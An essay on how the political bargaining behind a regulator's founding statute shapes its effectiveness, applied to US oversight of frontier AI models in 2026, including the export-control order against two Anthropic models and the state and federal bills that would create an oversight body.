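# How the political design of a new regulator shapes its effectiveness on frontier AI

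## What makes a regulator effective, and who oversees frontier AI in the United States now?

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set rules for an industry and to act against companies that break them. Congress has created dozens, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It has not yet created one for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers often define these as models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The companies that train them are called frontier developers, and the leading American ones are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

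A regulator's effectiveness depends partly on its staff and partly on choices other people made before it began operating. A law needs the agreement of legislators, interest groups and executive officials, who together form its enacting coalition, and they bargain over the new agency's structure as hard as over its goals. Some may want a weak agency, while others want a strong one but restrict what it can do because they know their opponents may later control it. Political scientists call this problem political uncertainty.

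### What the founding law settles

Congress creates an agency by passing an enabling statute. A US agency has no powers of its own, so nearly everything it does must be authorized by that statute or another one. If it exceeds that authority, a company can sue, and a court can strike the action down.

An agency's statute determines whether one director or a commission of several members leads it, how long they serve, and whether the president can dismiss them at will. Some statutes contain a removal protection, which lets the president dismiss an agency head only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The statute also determines how the agency is funded. Most agencies are funded by an appropriation, which Congress must vote for, usually each year, while some collect an assessment, a compulsory charge on the industry they regulate.

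Congress also sets the agency's powers. The agency may be able to demand documents, test products, issue fines or halt a sale, or it may only be able to publish advice. Congress can also decide whether the federal rules displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Procedures determine how the agency must use its powers. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual US procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule binds anyone. Finally, Congress gives the agency a mission, and has sometimes told a single agency both to promote an industry and to police it.

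A president can set up an office or program by executive order, without Congress. But an executive order can only direct how officials use powers they already have.

### Five tests of effectiveness

Counting rules or fines is a poor way to judge a regulator, since fines fall when companies behave well and also when inspectors stop looking. Five questions do better for frontier AI:

1. Can the regulator understand the models? Its staff must be able to test a frontier model, or check somebody else's tests, without taking the developer's word for the result.
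2. Can it act in time? Developers bring out new models every few months, so a decision that takes two years may concern a model that nobody uses any more.
3. Can it make its decisions stick? Companies have to obey, and the decision has to survive a lawsuit.
4. Does it treat companies alike? Two developers whose models pose the same danger should get the same answer, whatever their size and whatever the president thinks of them.
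5. Can it survive a change of government, with its staff and powers in working order?

A regulator will rarely do well on all five, because what helps with one often hurts another. Hearings and written reasons help it treat companies alike and win in court, but they slow it down. A structure that prevents the next president from gutting an agency also prevents repairs.

### Capture, insulation and weakness

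People who are unhappy with a regulator tend to call it "captured", which runs together several different conditions.

Industry capture means that regulated companies have steered regulation away from the public interest and toward their own. Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railroads. By the 1950s its commissioners were letting railroads and truckers agree on rates among themselves, and turning away new trucking firms that might have undercut those rates.

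Partisan capture means using a regulator to reward or punish companies for the benefit of the party or president in power. President Nixon tried it in 1972. He said on tape that the *Washington Post*, then investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing its television licenses, and within months people with ties to his campaign challenged the licenses of the paper's Florida stations.

An agency is insulated when its structure makes it hard for later politicians to steer, whatever they want from it. For example, members of the Federal Reserve's board serve fourteen-year terms, and the Fed pays its expenses out of its own earnings. This insulation does not make the Fed's decisions good or bad.

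Some agencies are weak even when no one has captured them. The Federal Election Commission has six members, no more than three from any one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation, so a violator can escape investigation if the vote ties along party lines.

Fixing one weakness in a regulator can make another worse. More money and power would help a weak agency, but would also make it more useful to a vindictive president who wants to punish opponents. Insulating the agency from presidential control reduces that danger, but may protect an agency that industry has already captured.

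### Oversight as of December 2026

No federal statute gives any agency the job of regulating frontier models. Bills before Congress would change that, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three of them as the serious contenders, but none has become law. As of mid-September, none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor.

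The government instead has a voluntary testing scheme, which President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack and a framework that developers could choose to join. The tests were to include a threshold, set by the director of the National Security Agency, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer in the scheme can ask whether a model still under development crosses the threshold. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government. That limited release may come well before the public one.

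The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model. Trump also wrote into the order that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), relying on one unnamed source, credits David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, with securing the voluntary design behind that wording, as well as the 30-day limit, while others pushed to make testing mandatory. A commentary in Just Security argued that, in any case, the administration could not lawfully have imposed permits without finding authority in an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

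Officials finished the framework in early August, but only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) could not establish which models it covered. Smaller developers also objected, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that critics feared officials were quietly deciding who gets a head start. While the framework is secret, companies outside the process cannot tell whether it is fair.

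Since then the White House has added company commitments and a task force. At the end of September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulatory (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force began work later that month on a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 its chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord", in Semafor's words (quoted in Political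 Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Control standards and board reviews have January deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The companies may well keep these promises. If one of them does not, the accord gives the task force no penalty to impose.

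### The export-control episode of June 2026

The government has some hard powers over AI companies, which Congress gave it for other purposes. It used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that a particular export needs a license. It covered two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied to every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

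The concern was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had told senior officials of a method for reaching the models' full hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* names Amazon as the apparent source. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, that it had found only minor vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the matter down, but outsiders had little to check its account against, because the government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*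 appeared.

Commerce then lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but kept the controls on Fable 5. His letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that joint work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, ending the eighteen-day episode. He wrote that a license was no longer required, in a post reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said that Fable would return worldwide the next day, the German broadcaster DW reported.

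With one letter, the government took a product with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users off the market in an evening, far faster than any notice-and-comment procedure could have. But the letter came after release, when stopping a model does the most damage to its customers. The voluntary scheme might have caught the problem earlier, but officials still had seven weeks left to design it. The episode is therefore evidence about the gap the scheme was supposed to fill, but only weak evidence about the scheme itself.

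It is harder to judge whether Commerce understood what it was stopping. Transformer found no formal testing and no agreed threshold behind the decision. But the government had access to expertise. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before launch working with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Commerce also has its own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government lacked a public procedure connecting the people who test models to the person who signs the letter.

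The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce officials had said that remote use of software is not an export. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the regulations may be "a strained fit". Anthropic obeyed the order anyway, but one of its customers, a legal technology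 company with employees in Canada, went to court.

The record looks worst on equal treatment. Only Anthropic received a letter, though Anthropic said a competitor's model could do the same things. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for clearance. Adam Conner, who also examined the unpublished framework, calls this de facto licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached the same conclusion.

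The evidence does not settle whether the action was partisan capture. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer thought it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Written reasons and a right of appeal are meant to settle such questions, and Anthropic had neither. Conner worries that a White House could later secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave the Democrats out.

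Opponents of a new regulator have a similar fear. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. That is a serious objection to a licensing agency, and later sections discuss it. But in June a choke point appeared without a dedicated regulator. A government official used a statute written for other purposes to make release decisions, and did not have to explain them.

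Five senators drew a similar conclusion in an August 3 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, asked what notice, evidence and appeal a company could expect, and called for a statutory framework. Anthropic had also said, on the night of the order, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. A statutory regulator would not necessarily have decided better, since Congress could easily create one with poor procedures or no technical staff.

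The arrangements of 2026 are also easy to undo. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, and a successor could end the testing scheme and the task force just as quickly. The successor could still use the export-control statute that Lutnick relied on.

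## Why do legislatures create agencies that are weak or hard to control?

A statute is harder to undo than the executive arrangements of 2026, because repeal normally takes both houses of Congress and the president. People who want oversight of frontier models to last therefore have good reason to want an enabling statute. But this durability also makes the drafting matter more to both sides. Supporters have to consider how their opponents could later use the agency, while opponents have to consider what concessions they can win during drafting, since they may not get another chance.

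Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, gave the best-known account of this bargaining in a 1989 book chapter, "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure". "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," he wrote, as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' reading notes. Moe blamed the design rather than incompetent officials, arguing that the people who decide an agency's structure usually want something from it other than good performance.

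### The bargain over structure

Moe starts from interest groups because he thinks legislators mostly supply the structures that organized groups ask for. If a group that had just won enough votes to create an agency could be sure of staying in power, it would want skilled professionals in the agency and would leave them fairly free, since they know the work better than the group does.

The groups that get an agency created may lose control of it to their opponents after the next election, so they try to bind it in advance. They can write its mandate and procedures into the statute in detail. They can rely on career professionals, who tend to resist political interference, and allow few political appointees. They can also put the agency in a friendly part of the government, limit formal oversight and send disputes to the courts. But officials working under a detailed statute cannot easily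 respond when the facts change, and the agency's supporters can no longer steer it either. Moe concluded that political uncertainty leads these groups to choose designs they "would never favor on technical grounds alone".

Winners also need votes from people who would rather have no agency at all. These opponents, whom Moe describes as "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy", may be unable to stop the bill, but they can bargain over how the agency will work. They ask for hearings, rights of appeal, formal assessments of what each decision will cost, and ways for politicians to intervene.

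An agency's supporters and opponents sometimes ask for the same provision. A supporter may want court review so that a hostile president cannot quietly stop enforcing the law, while an opponent may want it because lawsuits cause delay. Readers of the statute often cannot tell who asked for a clause or why.

Legislators rarely impose order on the resulting design. Moe thinks most of them care less about an agency's general policy than about being able to step in for particular constituents. Presidents do care about general policy, because voters and historians judge them on how well the whole government runs. But they also want central control, so they add their own appointees and reviews to the structure Congress created.

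Parties keep fighting over an agency after the law creating it passes, but Moe thinks the first choices about its design usually matter most. In *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), he explains that creating an agency takes a strong coalition because a bill can fail at many points in Congress. Those same obstacles then make the agency hard to change or abolish, so a much weaker coalition can defend it. In Britain, by contrast, a government with a solid majority in Parliament can rewrite a regulator's statute fairly easily, so it is harder for one government to bind its successors.

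Horn (1995), in *The Political Economy of Public Administration*, argues that legislators can limit even their own side's control of an agency to make a deal with an interest group credible. The group gives legislators campaign money and votes now but receives its benefits over many years. If it expects the next Congress to undo the deal, it will offer little. Legislators can therefore get more in return if they make the benefits last, and one way to do that is to design an agency that later politicians cannot easily redirect.

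Such commitments can also help the public. A company deciding whether to build an expensive testing program would want to know that the rules will still exist in five years. Carrigan and Poole (2015) count stability and deeper expertise among the benefits of an independent regulator, but warn that independence can weaken accountability and make industry capture more likely. Moe objects that the agency also affects people outside the deal, whose consent was not needed to create it.

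### Three agencies of the early 1970s

Moe illustrated his argument with three agencies that date from a few years when consumer, labor and environmental groups had unusual influence in Washington.

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972, with a structure that Moe called "a means of political attack and defense". Consumer advocates distrusted the existing departments and got an independent commission, with five members serving staggered seven-year terms and protected from removal at will. They also won a right for anyone to petition for a safety rule. But the statute required the commission to invite outsiders, including trade associations, to draft a standard before its own staff could normally do so. The commission issued its first standard under the act, for swimming pool slides, in 1976, and a court threw out part of it in 1978. Congress dropped the drafting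 requirement in 1981.

President Nixon assembled the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 from pollution programs in several departments, under a single administrator whom he could dismiss. Congress accepted his plan but never passed a general enabling statute for the agency, so environmental groups had to bind it through the laws it enforced. The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 ordered cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants from new cars by the mid-1970s, and let citizens sue if the administrator failed to perform a required duty. Presidents responded by having White House staff review the agency's rules. Moe called the result "a confounding mixture of congressional and presidential bureaucracy".

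The history of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) shows the bargaining in more detail. In January 1968 President Johnson proposed that the secretary of labor both set and enforce workplace safety standards. The US Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, and the bill never came to a vote. In 1969 Nixon proposed splitting the work. A five-member board would set standards, the Labor Department would inspect workplaces, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) would do research.

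The Chamber then switched sides. According to MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, it did so mainly because the board would take over from the Labor Department, but business leaders had also accepted that some law was inevitable. *Liberalism at Work*, Charles Noble's history of OSHA, explains that employers liked the plan because divided authority would make aggressive enforcement harder and most of the professionals qualified to sit on the board sympathized with employers.

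The unions wanted the Labor Department to handle everything. In late 1970 Senate Republicans came within two votes of replacing the unions' bill with Nixon's plan, and Senator Jacob Javits offered a compromise. Under it, the secretary of labor would set and enforce standards, but a separate commission would hear employers' appeals. The unions also gave up a clause that would have let the secretary close a plant where workers were in imminent danger.

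Moe saw both of his mechanisms in OSHA's design. He argued that labor burdened the agency with "awkward agency-forcing mechanisms" because it feared future governments, and that business imposed "an ingeniously fragmented set of bureaucratic arrangements" as a condition of a deal. De Figueiredo (2001) notes in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* that Moe counted a separate research institute in HEW among the concessions that crippled OSHA.

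The history supports only part of Moe's account. Johnson's bill, which business opposed, had already left the scientific work to HEW, and HEW and the Labor Department had been quarreling over the program since 1966. The separate institute may therefore have resulted more from that dispute than from sabotage. The appeals commission fits Moe's account better, since the Senate added it for employers.

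Noble also thinks business lost most of the fight. The final act was far stronger than the 1968 bill, partly because Republicans miscalculated. To win votes for the independent board, they had agreed to give workers new rights to join inspections and contest the agency's actions. House and Senate negotiators then dropped the board but kept those rights.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the winners' choice easier to see. Suppose a coalition can make its new agency steerable or insulated. A steerable agency is worth 10 to the coalition while its allies govern, because they can keep its rules up to date. It is worth −6 when opponents govern, because they can turn it against the coalition. An insulated agency is worth 5 whoever governs. If p is the chance that opponents hold power, the steerable agency is worth, on average:

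10(1 − p) − 6p = 10 − 16p

The insulated agency is the better choice when 10 − 16p is less than 5, which means p is above 5/16, or about 31%.

American coalitions usually face worse odds than that. The White House changed parties at five of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. With these payoffs, either party would give up half the agency's best value in return for protection.

Whether insulation is the better choice depends heavily on how much harm opponents could do. If they would neglect the agency, making it worth 0 under them, insulation would be better only when p was above 50%. If they could use the agency to do harm, making it worth −15, the threshold would fall to 20%. People who believe that the June 2026 export order against Anthropic was political have reason to expect a lot of harm, and so to prefer an agency that no president can easily steer.

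Now suppose an opponent can veto the bill, but the coalition can offer to weaken the insulated agency. At a fraction s of full strength, the coalition gains 5s and the opponent loses 4s. If the opponent loses nothing by blocking the bill, it will block every version. But if it expects to lose 1 without a deal, perhaps because the states will pass their own laws, it will accept any agency that leaves it no worse off than that. So s can be at most 1/4, and the coalition gets at most 1.25, compared with 5 at full strength and nothing if the bill fails.

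The agency now has a quarter of its intended strength. Because its supporters had to bargain with the opponent to pass the law, they will probably have to bargain again to strengthen the agency.

The opponent's expectations about what happens if the bill is blocked matter as much as its dislike of regulation. If it expected to lose 3 by blocking the bill, it would accept an agency at three-quarters strength. The Chamber of Commerce made a similar calculation in 1969, when it stopped trying to prevent a workplace safety law and began trying to shape one. A coalition can also offer the opponent something else, such as preemption of state law, in exchange for a stronger agency.

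### Who insulates, and how long it lasts

David Lewis, a political scientist at Vanderbilt, tested parts of this account on US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. When one party held Congress and the other held the White House, new agencies were more likely to have features that limit a president's control, such as a location outside the cabinet departments, leadership by a commission, and fixed terms. That fits the theory, because a Congress that distrusts the current president has an immediate reason to limit presidential control. Lewis and William Howell also found that agencies created by executive action were less insulated from presidential control than those created by statute. Trump's testing scheme and task force fit that pattern.

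Insulation seems at least to help agencies survive. Lewis, in *Adverse consequences of the politics of agency design for presidential management*, found that insulated agencies last longer than others. By his count, politicians had terminated 62 percent of the agencies created since 1946, and political turnover was a leading cause. In 1999, for example, the State Department absorbed two foreign-policy agencies, the United States Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

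These data have two limitations. Congress may insulate the agencies with the most determined supporters, who would have kept them alive anyway, and an agency can survive for decades without doing its job well. Researchers also struggle to measure what legislators intended. *The U.S. Congress and the Institutional Design of Agencies*, published in *Legislative Studies Quarterly*, tries to address this problem through interviews with congressional committee staff, whose answers supported several theories of agency design and cast doubt on one.

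Rui de Figueiredo, of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Moe treats political uncertainty as shared by all groups, when some expect to be in power most of the time and others hardly ever. He built a mathematical model to work out how this difference changes their choices.

In the model, two groups compete for office again and again. The winner can overturn the other's program or leave it alone. A program that stands alone is worth 1 to its owner in each term. If both stand, each group gets a smaller amount, β. Once a group overturns its rival's program, the rival retaliates whenever it can. Restraint therefore costs something now and brings protection later, which is worth least to a group that rarely loses. Both groups will show restraint only if:

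β ≥ 1 − δq

Here q is the weaker group's chance of winning an election, and δ is how much the groups value the next term compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, evenly matched groups can leave each other's programs alone as long as β is at least 0.55. If one group wins nine elections out of ten, β must be at least 0.91. Moe saw close competition as a reason to insulate agencies, but it can also give rivals a reason to leave each other's agencies alone.

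De Figueiredo then lets each group insulate its program the first time it wins office. The rival can no longer overturn an insulated program, but the program keeps only part of its value. If δ is 0.9, β is 0.5 and the rival does not insulate, a group that expects to win one election in ten gains from insulation if its program keeps at least about 32% of its value. A group that expects to win nine in ten gains only if its program keeps at least about 95%. Groups that expect to be out of power are therefore the most likely to insulate, and they end up with less effective programs. When the groups are evenly matched, both may insulate if their programs would lose little value, and neither may if the loss would be large.

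In Moe's cases, the consumer and environmental groups behind the CPSC and the EPA had unusually strong reasons to protect a brief success, because business had long shut them out. Moe did not examine what a group does when it expects to keep winning.

De Figueiredo uses radio as an example. Broadcasters led the campaign for the Radio Act of 1927. They faced little organized opposition and had no reason to expect much in the future. Congress gave the new Federal Radio Commission wide freedom to act in the "public interest", and in 1934 it gave similar freedom to the commission's replacement, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Courts could review the FCC's decisions only on narrow grounds.

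In his second example, the tariff, the weaker party changed the structure. Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in only five. Republicans generally raised tariffs and Democrats cut them. Of the eight major tariff laws he lists from 1890 to 1934, the only exception is the Republicans' 1909 act, which cut tariffs. In 1934 the Democrats gave the president much of the power over tariffs, hoping their cuts would last longer.

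De Figueiredo chose both brief examples to fit his model, so they cannot prove it. In the radio case, Congress could write a flexible statute partly because the industry expected to get on well with the regulator. A frontier AI agency might likewise be given broad powers and few constraints because the leading developers were confident they could influence it. Safety groups that expect to have influence only briefly would have more reason to insist on insulating the agency.

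Members of a coalition may also fear one another. *From classical to progressive liberalism* offers this explanation for the rise of US regulatory agencies from the late nineteenth century. Liberal reformers shared some aims with populists but feared that regulating business directly by statute would strengthen working-class movements that wanted more radical change. Agencies staffed by educated urban professionals let the reformers regulate business without giving their allies so much power.

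### When rival departments do the bargaining

Interest groups matter less in national security, where much of the work is secret and few voters follow the details. In *Flawed by Design* (1999), Zegart studied the founding of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council, where presidents and existing departments did most of the bargaining. The Army, the Navy, the State Department and the FBI had their own intelligence work or authority to protect, so they had reason to keep a new central body weak.

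The effects lasted. The Joint Chiefs kept an ineffective design for nearly forty years, until Congress reorganized the military in 1986. Zegart argues that the CIA's analysts never recovered from their agency's origins. Only the National Security Council escaped these effects, because several presidents used loopholes in the 1947 act to build up its staff. Members of Congress had little reason to repair the others. In a later essay, Zegart argues that intelligence oversight serves legislators' reelection prospects and their committees' turf better than it serves the national interest.

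Oversight of frontier AI has features of both national security and ordinary regulation. Intelligence officials already have leading roles in Trump's testing scheme and task force. Other departments could treat a new regulator as a rival, as the armed services treated the CIA. But frontier developers are rich and well organized, and can lobby in ways that nobody did over the Joint Chiefs. A statute might have to survive bargaining among departments as well as lobbying by developers.

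### Agencies that outgrew their design

An agency's founding law does not settle everything about its future, as the growth of the National Security Council's staff shows. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared three departments between 1862 and 1928 to study how civilian agencies gain power that their founders did not plan to give them. Officials in the Post Office and the Agriculture Department won real freedom to make policy, while those at the Interior Department largely failed to.

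Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when politicians defer to its wishes even though they would have preferred something else. They defer when the agency has a reputation for doing valuable work that nobody else can do and has supporters from many different groups, because overruling it would be politically damaging.

The Forest Service was one of his successes. In *America in decay*, Fukuyama describes it as the prototype of a merit-based bureaucracy, with university-trained foresters in place of political appointees. Its chief, Gifford Pinchot, cultivated newspapers, scientists and western ranchers. In 1905 he got Congress to move the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own bureau.

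Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), describes a similar case at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The law did not require proof that a drug worked, and it let the drug go on sale automatically after a set period unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept declaring the application incomplete until doctors in Europe linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective. Carpenter shows that FDA reviewers had been considering effectiveness before the law required them to.

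This is good evidence that a poor start doesn't always doom an agency, but weaker evidence that the start is unimportant. Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because a 1938 statute made companies apply to the FDA before selling a new drug. Without that requirement, she might have reported on the drug only after it was already in pharmacies.

An agency also earns a reputation slowly, by doing its work. CAISI could become known as the government's best tester of frontier models, but only if developers keep volunteering their models.

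### Caution about an uncertain technology

Legislators may limit an agency's powers because they are unsure which AI risks are serious or which tests work, although Moe's theory can make every limit look like sabotage. A rule that suits today's models may be useless in two years. If Congress gives an agency sweeping powers and protects it from later politicians, the agency's mistakes also become harder to correct, so starting with modest powers can be a sensible way to learn.

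But if legislators limit an agency's power because they are still learning, the statute should reflect that. It would let the agency collect information, fund staff who can understand it, and set a date for deciding whether the agency needs more power or less. Dividing authority among several bodies or adding extra rounds of appeal does little to reduce uncertainty. Those features look more like concessions to win opponents' votes, although some appeals also protect companies from arbitrary treatment.

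Radio was an uncertain technology too. The United States had no broadcast stations at the start of 1919 and 564 by 1922, according to figures de Figueiredo cites. Courts then ruled that the secretary of commerce could not refuse licenses under the existing law, and stations drowned each other out. Congress responded in 1927 by giving the radio commission broad powers, but it limited the commission's main licensing authority to one year. Congress renewed that authority several times before removing the time limit. In 1943 the Supreme Court cited the "new and dynamic" nature of the field in reading the FCC's powers broadly.

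The broadcasters wanted regulation, so a statute granting strong powers was easier to pass than a frontier AI law is likely to be. Still, Congress found an option between a weak regulator and a permanent strong one by giving the radio commission enough power to deal with the interference and setting a deadline that forced legislators to review the results.

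## What oversight bodies have the AI bills and laws of 2024 to 2026 set up?

State legislators were negotiating over a regulator for frontier models well before Congress had a serious bill. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. The bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division inside California's Department of Technology, funded partly by fees from developers. Developers would have certified their compliance to the division each year under penalty of perjury, and the division would have reviewed the certificates, issued guidance and published its findings.

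### California drops its Frontier Model Division

The division was in the bill for about six months and was never set up. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it could support the bill if he made several changes, including removing the division and narrowing the state's power to act before a model had done any harm. In August the Assembly's appropriations committee made both of those changes and removed the perjury penalty.

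The bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models but moved it to a different state agency. The board would have a say over matters such as which models the law covered. But developers would now send their compliance statements and incident reports to the attorney general, whose lawyers had no laboratory for checking them.

Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and the legislature passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. That had little to do with the division, which Wiener had given up to satisfy some of the bill's critics.

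A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which created no new regulator and gave no state agency the power to test a model or block its release. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions are out of date, but it cannot change them. Before the final vote, Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits.

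### New York adds an office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 without providing for a dedicated office. Developers would report incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and could face fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December. The changes brought most of the text close to California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But they also created an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office receives the reports and can write rules and charge developers for its costs, while the attorney general brings the lawsuits. The law takes effect in January 2027.

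The sponsors therefore conceded on fines but gained an office that can write rules. That may be a good trade, since a million dollars means little to a frontier developer and the office can correct its rules later. It is too early to know how well the office will work.

Illinois lawmakers passed a third law of this kind, SB 315, in May 2026. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, describes its purpose as more transparency and accountability for the largest models. Developers might now face different duties in each big state, which gave them a reason to want a federal law. In terms of the previous section's worked example, they now stood to lose more by blocking every federal bill.

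### The June draft gives CAISI a founding law

On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two more members from each party joined them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an op-ed in which the two lead sponsors wrote that such a policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

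Most of the duties in the draft came from the states. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office presented the draft as a way to turn the leading state laws into national standards. The draft's deadlines for reporting incidents match California's, at fifteen days normally and 24 hours when someone's life is in danger.

The draft also included the technical agency that California's law lacks. The Commerce Department had set up CAISI by its own choice, and a later secretary could close it. The draft would have written CAISI into statute and authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have had to vote separately to provide that money, but CAISI could also have charged large developers and evaluators fees, up to the cost of its work, and spent them without another vote.

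The secretary could have hired scientists and engineers outside the normal civil-service rules and paid them up to the vice president's salary. CAISI's director would have been included in any White House process on AI policy and could have sent assessments directly to the National Security Council.

A central task for the new CAISI was to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private evaluators that would audit developers and judge whether their safeguards were adequate. CAISI could discipline IVOs and refer developers to the attorney general, who could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or a court order enforcing the rules. State attorneys general could receive incident reports and could also sue.

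Even so, this was not a simple case of a strong agency:

- The draft gave CAISI's director 27 separate duties. Running the system of evaluators was the 24th, after a list of high-priority occupations for job training and tools for detecting synthetic content.
- It barred any government from using information that companies shared with CAISI to regulate those companies. Read literally, that could cover the audit reports, although the same section told CAISI to refer problems in those reports for enforcement.
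- CAISI's founding section expired after three years, roughly when the money ran out.

The radio commission's early licensing power had a time limit too. But CAISI would have spent part of its three years getting started. The secretary would have had up to 60 days to establish it and another three months to name a director, and developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks. That would have left Congress with perhaps two years of results to judge it by.

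The most disputed provision would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call noted that it had already brought Trahan significant criticism. "The Obernolte-Trahan bill replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner.

### The July bill has more power and less capacity

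Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as H.R. 9925. It no longer mentioned CAISI and instead had an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill created this post in one line of its definitions, which gave only the title and the words "who shall be appointed by the Secretary".

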